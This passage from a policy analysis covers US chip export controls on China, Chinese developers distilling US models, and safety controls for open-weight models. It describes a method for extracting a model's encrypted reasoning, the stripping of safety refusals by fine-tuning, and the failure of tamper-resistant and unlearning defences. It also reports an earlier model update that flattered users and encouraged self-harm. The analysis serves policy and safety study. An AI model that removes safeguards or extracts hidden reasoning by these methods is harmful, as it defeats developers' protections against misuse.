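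That limit is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. This equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), or about 330 of its newer ones, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*. With 16-bit numbers, 12 million TPP is 7.5 × 10¹⁷ operations per second. Running at 40% of that speed, the chips would perform nearly 10²⁵ operations in a year, about half as many as the largest Chinese training run.

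A Chinese company could therefore still rent enough computing power for many experiments without its supplier needing a licence, but not enough to train a leading model quickly. It might rent below the limit from several data centres, but the rule adds together the capacity of linked sites, so the company would have to keep them unlinked and could not use them together for one large training run.

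The rule has other gaps. It exempts compute used only for commercial recommender systems, the programs that choose which products or videos to show people. It regulates exported chips, so it seems not to cover data centres inside the United States. BIS will decide licence applications case by case, which leaves room for exceptions. The rule may also be open to challenge in court, since BIS had asked Congress for power over remote access. In January the House passed a bill to grant that power, but it had not become law when BIS issued the rule.

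China's foreign ministry called the rule economic coercion. The commerce ministry said it departed from "the important consensus reached by the two heads of state" and promised countermeasures if the US persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

### Where Chinese compute comes from

Chinese companies' reaction to the rule suggests that they rely heavily on rented chips. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said it "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the rule could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year, whereas licensed sales to China, at $2.4 billion a quarter, would come to less than $10 billion a year.

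If Jefferies is roughly right, overseas data centres were a much larger source of compute for Chinese companies than licensed chips. The forecast is only a rough guide, because it may include lost sales to other customers in the countries that now need licences. Kress expects no effect on Nvidia's total revenue, because other buyers are waiting for the same chips. If many of those buyers are US companies, the rule could widen the gap by giving them more compute as well as leaving Chinese companies with less.

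Smuggling is harder to measure. US officials have accused DeepSeek and Moonshot of training on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which Washington has never allowed Nvidia to sell to China. The Indian Express describes a study that found signs of Blackwell training in numerical patterns in the published weights of leading Chinese models. This is plausible, because chip generations handle low-precision numbers differently and may leave traces in the weights. But these traces can't show where the chips were, because a company that rented Blackwell chips in Malaysia before November would leave the same pattern as one that smuggled them into Shenzhen.

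Huawei makes the main Chinese alternative, the Ascend chip. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 of them that year. The 600,000 H200s reportedly held in Hong Kong would be three times that number. Kessler had a reason to give a low number, since it suggests that the controls work, and Huawei has had more than a year to expand production since then. The controls of December 2024 matter because even if Huawei can make enough processors, it can't turn them into useful AI chips without enough high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

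Still, Huawei's chips are good enough for some large models. MiniMax built its M4 to run on them. A company can design a model for Huawei's chips while running its experiments on Nvidia's, so M4 doesn't show that MiniMax could manage without Nvidia.

Chinese developers' statements about their own limits mostly support the view that compute holds them back. DeepSeek's technical report on its V3.2 model, published in December 2025, attributes the model's narrower general knowledge to less training compute. Developers may prefer to blame a shortage rather than their own methods, but Moonshot turned away paying customers in July, which few companies would do by choice.

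### Do the controls buy time for safety?

Supporters of the controls argue that a longer lead gives democracies time to make powerful AI safe. Amodei's argument about slowing down depends on such a lead. The evidence supports the first part of this case, that less compute means weaker models. On the assumptions above, the lag would eventually grow by about two months if the November rule cut Chinese developers' compute by a third. Defenders could use those months to fix weaknesses, as UK AISI suggests.

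The second part, that anyone will use the time for safety, has much less support. The rule doesn't require US companies to use a longer lead for testing, and they could equally use it to train the next model sooner. The Commerce Department justifies the rule on grounds of national security and US technological leadership. For the controls to improve safety, some other law or agreement would have to make companies use the time for it.

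Opponents argue that the controls push China to build its own chip industry. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* describes Jensen Huang, who resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November, as the loudest advocate of selling to China. Beijing turned away H200 chips that Chinese companies needed because it wanted to reduce the country's dependence on US technology, which supports part of the opponents' argument. It also suggests that lifting the controls now would not reverse Beijing's policy of reducing that dependence. China had wanted technological self-reliance since well before 2022, so the controls probably sped up an existing effort. They also slow that effort by keeping out equipment and memory, and it isn't clear which effect is larger.

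Enforcement affects that balance too. In February 2026, Applied Materials agreed to pay $252 million for illegally sending about $126 million worth of chipmaking equipment to China through South Korea in 2021 and 2022. The penalty may deter other companies, but the buyer could already have been using the equipment for years.

Another objection is that a shortage of chips encourages Chinese developers to make efficient open models, which spread widely. Jin and colleagues' data on forks are consistent with this but don't establish it. Efficiency also helps China catch up less than one might expect, because US companies can use any method that Chinese developers publish. If only Chinese developers had an improvement that made their chips three times as productive, it would cut the delay from a tenfold shortage by nearly five months, but most of that gain would disappear once they published the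 method. For safety, the bigger concern may be that the published model is cheap enough for many more people to run.

The controls have made diplomacy harder but so far haven't stopped it. BIS released the rule three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, and The Straits Times, in *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*, expected it to affect the two countries' first AI dialogue. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reported that the leaders still met on friendly terms. But a friendly meeting is weak evidence that officials will cooperate on technical matters afterwards, and Beijing had not ruled out retaliation.

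### Could Washington trade chips for safety commitments?

The United States has already bargained with access to chips. Trump allowed the H200 sales after a summit with Xi, and in return the US government collected a tariff. The government could in principle ask for safety commitments instead, such as tests for dangerous capabilities before a Chinese company publishes a large model's weights.

H200s would buy little, since Beijing has been refusing most of them. It objected much more strongly to losing access to rented chips, which are often newer and which Chinese companies can use without waiting for an import licence. Rental also suits a bargain better than sale. The United States can't take back a chip once it is in China, but a data centre can cut off a customer who breaks an agreement. (The cut-off would not affect weights the customer had already trained.)

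BIS could do this through the licences it already issues. The H200 rule requires buyers to screen their customers, and the November rule requires data centres to know their customers. A licence to rent more than 12 million TPP to a Chinese developer could similarly require the developer to test its models and share the results. The extra access would reduce the US lead, by about three months if it halved the Chinese shortage. To be worthwhile, the developer's commitment would need to reduce danger by more than three extra months of preparation would.

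Such a deal would face serious obstacles. Beijing already objects to the rule as "long-arm jurisdiction", and would probably object more to US conditions on what Chinese companies publish. In Washington, members of both parties want tighter controls, and John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, welcomed the new rule as closing "dangerous export control loopholes". US negotiators would also need a way to check that the tests were honest, and the chips themselves might help with that. A condition on rented compute would not apply to a company that trained only on Huawei chips, so the US will have less leverage as China's own chip supply grows.

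The two governments have a reason to talk soon, because their trade truce runs until 10 January 2027 and the 90-day period for existing data-centre customers ends in mid-February.

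## How much do Chinese developers gain by training on US models' outputs?

If Chinese developers have a tenth or less of their US rivals' compute, they are closer to the frontier than one would expect from that shortage. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes their progress "in significant part" to distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another. There is good evidence that Chinese companies do this on a large scale, but how much they gain from it is much less certain.

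### How distillation works

A developer collects prompts, such as programming tasks, mathematics problems or questions from its own users. It sends them to a stronger model, the teacher, and saves the answers. It throws out bad ones, for example programs that fail their tests, and trains its own model, the student, on the rest. For a prompt *x* and an answer made of tokens y₁ to yₙ, training adjusts the student's weights to reduce

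L = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁),

where p is the probability the student gives to the token the teacher actually wrote. Pre-training uses the same calculation on ordinary text.

A company that distils its own model has an advantage over outsiders because it can see the probability the teacher model gives to every possible token. If the teacher gives one word 70% and another 25%, the student model can learn both numbers, whereas an outsider sees only the chosen word. Outsiders therefore want the teacher's reasoning trace, the working it writes before its answer, which gives the student many more steps to imitate. The Jamestown Foundation, a US research institute, counts reasoning among the most expensive abilities to develop.

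The teacher can also set tasks or grade the student's own attempts. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek used Claude as a grader. A student trained this way isn't limited to copying answers, so it could in principle surpass its teacher at some tasks.

Distillation is ordinary practice, and US companies use it to turn their large models into cheaper ones. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, the US developers' industry body, separates authorised from "adversarial" distillation by whether the original model's developer permits it. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, so a Chinese developer that queries Claude through a reseller breaks Anthropic's terms whatever it does with the answers.

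Distilling a model in breach of its developer's terms is not obviously theft, though US officials call it that. The distiller never obtains the original model's weights. Fortune (2026) notes that Anthropic itself paid $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors who accused it of downloading pirated books for training.

### What the student learns

The best-known experiment is in DeepSeek's R1 paper of January 2025. The company trained smaller models on about 800,000 examples, most of them worked solutions from R1. A Qwen model with 32 billion weights then solved 72.6% of the problems in AIME 2024, a mathematics contest, compared with 79.8% for R1 itself. The same base model reached only 47% when DeepSeek instead trained it by reinforcement learning on its own attempts. Training on R1's outputs thus gave a better result with less computing power.

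A model can improve a lot from very few examples. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained another 32-billion-weight Qwen model on 1,000 problems with reasoning traces from Google's Gemini. Its score on the same contest rose from 27% to 50%. A thousand examples can't contain much mathematics, so they probably helped the model make better use of what it had learned in pre-training, which still takes a great deal of compute.

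Distillation may not help with skills that the prompts didn't call for. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained small models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters rated the models' answers as competitive with ChatGPT's, but the models had copied its style better than its knowledge and had improved little on tasks that the training examples didn't cover.

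Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), by contrast, reports that in the company's own experiments, distillation helped a student model towards dangerous abilities in cyberattack and biology even when the exchanges it trained on contained little about either. Both findings can be true if learning to reason helps a model in other subjects and learning facts does not, because the models of 2023 learned mostly from short answers, which show little reasoning. But Anthropic benefits if governments take distillation seriously, so an independent repeat of its experiments would be valuable.

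None of these experiments tested the models on original research. A student model trained on worked solutions learns only from problems its teacher can already solve. To get beyond those problems, its developer has to find new methods or run reinforcement learning at scale, both of which require chips.

### The accusations

In 2024, Microsoft's researchers saw people they linked to DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's service, according to Just Security. In February 2026, OpenAI told US lawmakers that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on US models by disguised methods (The Deep View, *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning*, 2026). Eleven days later, Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had together used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

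Anthropic says it matched account details to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff and traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers. It caught MiniMax before the company released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. An ordinary customer might also switch that quickly, but would not send millions of similar prompts through false accounts.

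Anthropic made a much larger claim in its September report, saying that Alibaba had more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July, using a fixed prompt that made Claude write out its reasoning. Anthropic says Alibaba used these exchanges to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. It also says Alibaba used Claude to help build training environments and study new model designs. That may also have sped up Alibaba's work, though it isn't distillation.

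According to the same report, Moonshot secretly passed some of its customers' requests to Claude and kept the answers for training. DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Moonshot fed Claude their users' conversations, including names, email addresses and company data. If this is right, some people who chose a Chinese service had their data sent to a US company without their knowledge.

The National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) made their own accusation on 8 September. According to MeriTalk, they named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies also said the Chinese government was probably aware (Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026)).

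On 30 September, OpenAI said that actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI had led a campaign to extract its models' reasoning. OpenAI encrypts this reasoning and sends the encrypted block to the customer's software, which returns it with the next request. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*, the operators took encrypted blocks from one conversation and asked a model in another to decrypt them. Outside researchers had independently found a similar weakness at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They gave a strong model's encrypted reasoning to a weaker model from the same company, which wrote it out in plain text.

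| Accuser | Accused | Volume claimed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February 2026 | DeepSeek | Over 150,000 exchanges |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Moonshot | Over 3.4 million exchanges |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | MiniMax | Over 13 million exchanges |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | Alibaba | Over 151 million exchanges, May to July |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | Moonshot | Almost 300,000 customer requests in ten days, through 5,380 accounts |
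| NSA, FBI and CISA, September 2026 | Six companies | Billions of tokens in millions of interactions since late 2024 |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | People linked to Moonshot | 16,000 extraction requests from over 4,000 accounts, not all necessarily Moonshot's |

The number of exchanges is a poor guide to how much a developer gains. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were far fewer than Alibaba's, but they were still 150 times the number of examples that greatly improved the model in *s1*. The 16,000 requests that OpenAI reported may have yielded very little; OpenAI didn't disclose how many succeeded. Most came on 24 and 25 July, after Moonshot launched Kimi K3, so those requests can't have contributed to the model as launched, but they could have helped with the post-training of K3.1 Pro.

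### Kratsios and Kimi K3

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, made the most specific charge in July, within a week of the launch of Moonshot's K3. He accused the company of distilling Anthropic's Fable 5 through an internal platform that switched between access routes to avoid detection. He did not explain how the government knew, according to CyberScoop. *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (Gordon, 2026) reported that Moonshot had advertised K3 as performing "competitively" with Fable 5.

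Some public evidence also suggests that Kimi K3's training data contained text written by Claude. The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3* reports that Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the safety organisation Redwood Research, found that K3 identified itself as Claude in a significant share of its answers. This doesn't establish how Moonshot got the text, which could have come from conversations on the public internet or saved ones sold by proxy operators.

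Anthropic's September report offers more direct support. It mentions one distillation case involving a Fable- or Mythos-class model, presumably Fable, since Anthropic saw no attempts to distill Mythos. But Fable was less than two months old when K3 came out. Moonshot could hardly have pre-trained a model with 2.8 trillion weights in that time, so Fable's outputs could have influenced only the last part of K3's training.

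Moonshot denied creating K3 by distillation. Researchers quoted in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) objected that there was no evidence for the charge, and some pointed to K3's technical innovations. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thought it "too early" to tell whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models. Two months later, OpenAI blamed people associated with Moonshot for a distillation attack, but it offered no hard evidence, according to *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026).

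DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded publicly to Anthropic's February post when TechInformed covered it. The Insider's *Anthropic обнаружила 5380 фиктивных аккаунтов* reports that China's commerce ministry responded to the agencies' September advisory by saying the accusations had no "factual or legal basis" and threatening countermeasures if Washington acted to suppress Chinese AI companies.

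Few people have the evidence to answer this question. Anthropic and OpenAI hold the logs, cloud companies and payment firms hold some of the account records, and the Chinese developers know what they trained on. An auditor with access to the US logs could confirm who sent the queries, but would need the developers' training records to learn how the answers were used. Anthropic's account is detailed and other companies have partly corroborated it, so large-scale querying by several Chinese developers is very likely. Its claim about how much those developers gained from Claude is weaker, because Anthropic can't see how they trained their models.

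### Do weak results on unfamiliar tasks give distillation away?

Some observers look for evidence in the models' weaknesses. The Decoder, for example, suggests that K3 scores lower on cyber tests than on general ones because Claude's outputs contain little about advanced attacks.

The same gap has other possible causes, none of which requires querying Claude. Moonshot may have trained K3 less on cyber tasks. It also chose which benchmarks to publish, and none of them tested cyber, so the published results showed K3's strengths but not its weaknesses. Public test questions may also have entered K3's training data and raised its general scores.

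K3 was also well behind on FrontierMath, which counts against The Decoder's explanation because Anthropic has no reason to block mathematics. A general weakness on the hardest tasks would explain both the mathematics and cyber results. Anthropic's own research also counts against the explanation, because if distilled reasoning improves cyber ability without cyber examples, a distilled model needn't be weak at cyber.

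DeepSeek V4's drop on CAISI's private programming test is no more conclusive, since OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini had the same drop. (GPT-5.4 mini isn't a perfect comparison, because companies often distil their small models from their own large ones.)

Weak results on unfamiliar tasks are therefore only slight evidence that a model was heavily distilled. Suppose 80% of heavily distilled models and 60% of other models showed this weakness. Seeing it should raise someone's confidence that a model was heavily distilled from 50% to only 57%. A better test would be to look for traces of a particular teacher model in the model's answers, such as the teacher's unusual mistakes.

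### What distillation is worth in months

The size of the chip shortage puts a rough upper limit on how much distillation helps Chinese developers. A fivefold shortage would account for the whole measured lag, leaving no gain to attribute to distillation. If the shortage is 25-fold, the lag is about seven months shorter than the shortage alone would produce, and distillation, better data and more efficient methods together explain the difference. Distillation probably shortens the lag by somewhere between zero and seven months, but nobody has the figures to narrow that range.

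Dependence on US models' outputs matters most if the supply stops. Suppose a Chinese developer is advancing at the same pace as the frontier and gets a share *s* of its progress from those outputs. Without them, it would fall *s* months further behind every month. A year without access would add three months to the lag if the share were a quarter, and six months if it were half. A developer that didn't depend on US outputs would keep advancing at the same pace, and would catch up if US companies slowed down.

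CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, argues that distillation helps China remain "an even faster follower". Kratsios suggested in April that the advantage might not last, because US companies were getting better at detecting distillation (Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026)).

GLM-5.3 gives reason to doubt that withholding a model is enough to stop Chinese developers from catching up. Anthropic never offered Mythos Preview to the public and saw no attempts to distil it, yet Z.ai's GLM-5.3 came close to its score on ExploitBench within five months. Z.ai is one of the companies in the agencies' advisory, so it may have learned from weaker US models, but it evidently didn't need Mythos Preview's outputs to get that close.

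### Countermeasures and their costs

Account checks are the simplest defence. Anthropic has tightened them for educational accounts, security researchers and start-ups, the account types that distillers abused most. The checks also delay honest users, which Helen Toner (2026) described in her Senate testimony as a trade-off between preventing misuse and keeping products easy to use.

Detectors look for many accounts sending similar prompts. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign made nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. That is roughly 850 per account, which a busy company's software could easily match, so mistakes are likely. If one account in 1,000 belonged to a distiller, a detector that caught 90% of distillers and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else would flag 11 innocent customers for each distiller it caught. Bans don't end a campaign either. When Anthropic closed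 Alibaba's first pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba switched to another.

Companies can also make the outputs less useful for training. OpenAI now holds back streamed text that might reveal hidden reasoning, and no longer lets anyone replay another user's encrypted block. But hiding the reasoning also prevents honest customers from inspecting it, which makes errors harder to find.

The case of Mythos suggests that releasing a model only to selected customers protects it better, but the developer gives up sales, and many defenders can't use the model to fix their systems.

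The broadest measure so far was the temporary suspension of foreign access to Anthropic models in June 2026. Such a suspension would block accounts registered in Singapore and Japan, as most of Moonshot's 5,380 accounts were, but not proxies that appear to be American. It would also block every lawful customer abroad. A foreign company that has lost access to a US service once has a good reason to download a Chinese model, because nobody can withdraw it afterwards.

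US officials have considered punishing the developers instead. In July the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, raised the possibility of sanctions within weeks (The Next Web, *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*). Officials also held preliminary talks about putting Moonshot on the Entity List, which restricts exports to named companies (Schwartz, *U.S. Investigates Chinese AI Companies’ Access to Chips Amid Moonshot Accusations*). Sanctions could reach companies that account bans can't, but they would risk the retaliation Beijing has threatened and might hurt US firms that build on Chinese open models. Kratsios tried to avoid that harm to US firms by condemning covert distillation while defending open models and legitimate distillation (Axios, *White House draws new AI line on China*, 2026).

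### Do safeguards carry over?

Anthropic says Claude's safeguards do not transfer to a model distilled from it. This is necessarily true of the filters around the service, because the distilled model learns only from Claude's text. A model trained on Claude's refusals would learn to refuse similar requests, but a developer collecting useful answers has good reason to discard them. In his April memo, Kratsios went further and claimed that distillation lets foreign developers deliberately strip out protections (Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026)).

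The behaviour of Chinese models is consistent with a partial transfer from US models but doesn't establish one. GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's openly malicious questions, while K3 helped with every attack its testers requested. However, Z.ai could have trained GLM-5.2's refusals itself, without using US models' outputs.

A student model can sometimes acquire its teacher's traits from data that seems unrelated to them. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) gave a model a fondness for owls and had it write only number sequences. A student trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too. Harmful tendencies spread the same way, even after the researchers filtered out suspicious numbers. But the effect generally failed when teacher and student came from different base models. Claude's character is therefore unlikely to pass unnoticed into Kimi or Qwen, which have their own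 base models.

But developers can copy behaviour on purpose. Anthropic saw DeepSeek ask Claude for "censorship-safe" answers to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to teach its own models to avoid those subjects. A Chinese developer could use the same method to teach its models to refuse requests about weapons or cyberattacks as carefully as Claude does. Collecting Claude's refusals would be as easy as collecting its programming answers, though it would break the same terms of service.

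## Which rules stop working once weights are public, and which still work?

Most rules for AI assume that a developer runs its model on its own servers and can step in when something goes wrong. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes how little of this control remains once a model's weights are public. Anyone who downloads the weights can train away the model's refusals, including any that a Chinese developer copied from Claude. What control remains depends on who runs the copy, which may be a host, such as a cloud company that sells access to the model, or a user with private machines.

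### Eight tools of control

| Tool | Closed model | Hosted open-weight model | Private copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Developer can see every request | Host can see its own customers' requests | Only the user can see requests |
| Account bans | Work until the user opens a new account | Work at one host; the user can switch to another | No account to ban |
| Identity checks | Developer can require them | Each host decides | Possible only when someone downloads weights or rents chips |
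| Patches | Reach every user at once | Each host decides whether to install them | User decides |
| Withdrawal | Works | Every host would have to agree | Impossible |
| Incident reporting | Developer has the logs | Host has the logs | Victims and investigators have to report |
| Testing before release | Works, and can continue afterwards | Works if it comes before publication | Works if it comes before publication |
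| Liability | Developer is easy to identify | Host and business customers are within reach | User, if anyone can find them |

A host can do nearly everything a closed developer can to prevent misuse. But anyone with enough chips can become a host, and a customer banned by one host can rent the same model from another that day. Strict hosts therefore risk losing business to lax ones without preventing much misuse. Developers can publish a filtering program alongside the weights, but anyone running a private copy can leave it off.

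In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, so OpenAI went back to the previous one. It could not have done this with its open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month, according to Casper and colleagues.

Requiring a company to report incidents helps only if the company finds out about them. The developer of a published model may learn of misuse from the news. The security company CrowdStrike, not DeepSeek, documented the ARTEX attacks. For privately run copies, reporting duties would have to fall on victims and the firms that investigate for them.

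Testing before release still works for open-weight models if testers examine the version attackers will use. To do this, they need to remove the refusals, fine-tune the model on harmful examples and then measure what it can do. According to Casper and colleagues, OpenAI's gpt-oss is the only frontier open-weight model whose developer has reported such fine-tuning tests before release. Tests also have to finish early enough for someone to act on the results. UK AISI and CAISI published their results for Kimi K3 on 23 July, four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights. No US or British rule required Moonshot to wait.

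Liability depends on finding someone to sue. Licences such as MIT disclaim all responsibility for what the model does, and a criminal who runs a private copy is hard to find. A business that builds the model into a product is easier to hold responsible. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive takes this approach for products sold after 9 December 2026. It exempts free open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, but a company that puts such software in its own product is liable for defects.

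### Why built-in safeguards don't last

Safety training mostly changes how a model uses its knowledge without removing that knowledge. A model that refuses to discuss a toxin has usually still learned about it in pre-training. A fairly small adjustment to the weights taught it to refuse, and another can undo that. The developer must choose a defence before releasing the weights, whereas an attacker can try many changes in private and keep whatever works. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard, so the realistic aim is to make attackers need a lot of both.

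Removing a model's safeguards still takes little training. Researchers measure resistance to removal in training steps, each of which adjusts the weights once after a batch of examples. Ordinary safety training and "unlearning" methods, which are meant to make a model forget, have repeatedly failed within dozens of steps. Developers of tamper-resistant methods often report that their methods survive fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples, but when other researchers attacked such methods, the best lasted only several hundred steps. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) adds that unlearning tends to obscure knowledge instead of removing it. Fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples has broken some of the best methods.

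These results are hard to compare because some are measured in examples and others in steps, and each group chooses its own attacks and definition of success. To make results easier to compare, *TamperBench* (2026) runs the same nine attacks on 21 open-weight models, some with added defences.

Filtering the training data is more promising, because a model can't reveal dangerous material it hasn't learned. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights on data filtered to remove material related to biological threats. The models resisted thousands of steps of fine-tuning. Filtering took less than 1% as much computation as training, but it also removed many harmless documents.

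Filtering may not be enough for a large Chinese release. Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many weights, and larger models may learn more from whatever the filter misses. OpenAI's filtering of gpt-oss's training data did little. A filtered model could still answer questions about biological threats if someone gave it a textbook or paper containing the answer, and many models can now search for such papers themselves. Even thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, according to Casper and colleagues. An attacker without expertise might have more trouble finding good training examples than paying for the chips, but nobody has established how much that would hinder them.

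Filtering training data seems to work best for a whole scientific field, such as the biology of dangerous pathogens. Cyberattack knowledge is harder to filter out because it also helps people write and repair software. Moonshot removed cyber data from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training, including its reinforcement learning, but this seems only to have slowed the growth of its models' cyber ability. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the model still outperformed its predecessor on the company's internal test, and that nobody outside the company has verified the scores.

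Some researchers propose that a developer publish most of a model's layers and keep the rest on a server, so that the developer could disable the model by switching off the server. But users may be able to reconstruct the missing layers, and the model would run more slowly because the user's machine and the server would have to exchange data for every token. Encrypting the weights would keep users from getting a usable copy, but current methods only work for models with up to tens of millions of weights, and K3 has roughly 100,000 times as many. With either method, users couldn't run the model independently, so it would no longer be open-weight. A developer could still use these methods for a trial period before publishing the full model.

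### The lag as time to prepare

If a US company builds a closed model with a dangerous new ability, a rule restricting access to vetted users makes most attackers wait until an open-weight model catches up. The delay is roughly equal to the lag between open-weight and closed models. In July, UK AISI put that lag at four to seven months for cyber abilities. In September, Mozilla estimated that open-weight models were three to six months behind overall, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*. Once an open-weight model catches up, the rule does little about that ability, though it can still delay access to newer ones.

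The time before an open-weight equivalent comes out is useful only to people who know about the ability and can work on defences. Suppose a closed model is ready in January, a testing rule delays its release until April, and an open-weight equivalent comes out in August. Defenders have seven months if they get access during the tests, and four if they have to wait for the release. A rule that kept all defenders out until April would waste three of the seven months.

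A closed model first completed the whole attack on The Last Ones, UK AISI's simulated company network, in April 2026. Kimi K3 completed it in July, in one of ten attempts. By then, four publicly released closed models had done so. Defenders had about three months between the first closed-model success and Kimi K3's.

That probably understates the time they had, because K3 was much less reliable than the best closed models, which completed the attack in six and seven of their ten attempts. Reliability matters most when someone is watching the network. Suppose an attacker keeps trying until it either succeeds or gets caught. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and defenders notice a failed attempt and shut the attacker out with probability *q*, the attacker eventually succeeds with probability

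P = p / (p + (1 − p)q).

| Failed attempts that defenders notice | Attacker succeeds in 10% of attempts | Attacker succeeds in 70% of attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| One in five | 36% | 92% |
| Half | 18% | 82% |

This assumes that attempts are independent and that defenders never interrupt a successful one, so the figures are only illustrative. On an unmonitored network, the less reliable model still succeeds but takes longer. Even modest monitoring stops it most of the time but barely hinders the more reliable one. Monitoring therefore gives an organisation extra time, from when open-weight models first succeed until they succeed reliably.

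Defenders could use that time to install overdue updates, divide their networks so that one stolen password doesn't open everything, and set up alarms and offline backups. They could also use the best closed models to look for flaws. Anthropic gave selected partners access to Mythos Preview in April for this purpose, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Similarly, Z.ai warned organisations about flaws in their systems before it published its open-weight model GLM-5.3, as Ding and Anderson reported.

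Whether four or seven months is enough depends on how fast defenders work. If they fix half of the remaining weak networks every three months, 40% are still exposed after four months and 20% after seven. If fixing half takes a year, 79% are still exposed after four months and 67% after seven. At that slower pace, three extra months of lag protect few organisations, and governments would do better to speed up the repairs.

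The argument works less well for biology. A software company can send out a patch in days, but developing and distributing a vaccine takes much longer, and nothing comparable to a patch protects everyone from a new pathogen. A few months could be enough to tighten checks on suppliers of dangerous materials, but is unlikely to be enough for much else.

Rules on closed models also provide no delay if an open-weight developer reaches an ability first, or if someone steals the closed model's weights. The first case seems unlikely while Chinese developers are months behind. Theft would eliminate the thief's lag, so a rule that restricts access should also require good security.

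### The case for publishing

Supporters of open weights doubt that delay does more good than harm. In July 2026, a group of companies including Nvidia asked the US government to avoid "premature restrictions on open models that stifle competition or drive innovation overseas". ComplexDiscovery's *Open Weights, Open Questions* lists AMD, GitHub and SpaceX among the 77 early signatories. OpenAI and Google, which sell closed models, added their names after the first version appeared, while Anthropic and Amazon didn't sign. More than 230 companies and organisations eventually signed.

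Publishing weights lets outsiders check a developer's claims. CAISI could test GLM-5.2 on its own servers, without needing Z.ai's permission or wondering whether Z.ai had altered the service for the test. Researchers can also study a model's internal workings, which they can't do through a chat window. Casper and colleagues, who take the dangers seriously, credit DeepSeek R1 with making independent safety research on a near-frontier model possible. Competition from cheap open models also holds down the price of closed ones.

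The argument about independence has become stronger in 2026. Grogan (2026), in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, points out that a government with its own copy of the weights doesn't depend on a vendor's policies or finances. The US government had just designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and excluded it from government contracts. Grogan's larger claim, that open models had reached frontier performance, conflicts with nearly every measure of the lag, but even a model some months behind provides this independence. The suspension of foreign access to Anthropic's models in June gave customers abroad a practical reason to value that independence.

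Critics reply that most of these benefits don't require publishing the most dangerous models. Government institutes can test a model before its weights come out, as they did with K3, and developers can give selected researchers deeper access. Hospitals and start-ups that want independence can usually manage with a model that can't attack a company network. Dario Amodei has called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good, and supports mandatory safety tests for sufficiently capable models, whether open or closed. dri.es' *Responsibility follows control*, which favours open weights, describes the disagreement similarly. Both sides accept that published weights can create risk, but they differ on when that risk justifies restricting a release, and on whether restrictions would improve safety or mostly concentrate power in the largest companies. Anthropic sells closed models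 and would gain from strict limits on open ones, while Nvidia gains when more people run models on their own chips.

Özcan argues in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that without agreed release standards, every new open-weight model is an "uncontrolled experiment on the public". Any such standards need a way to decide which models are too dangerous to publish.

### What does one more release add?

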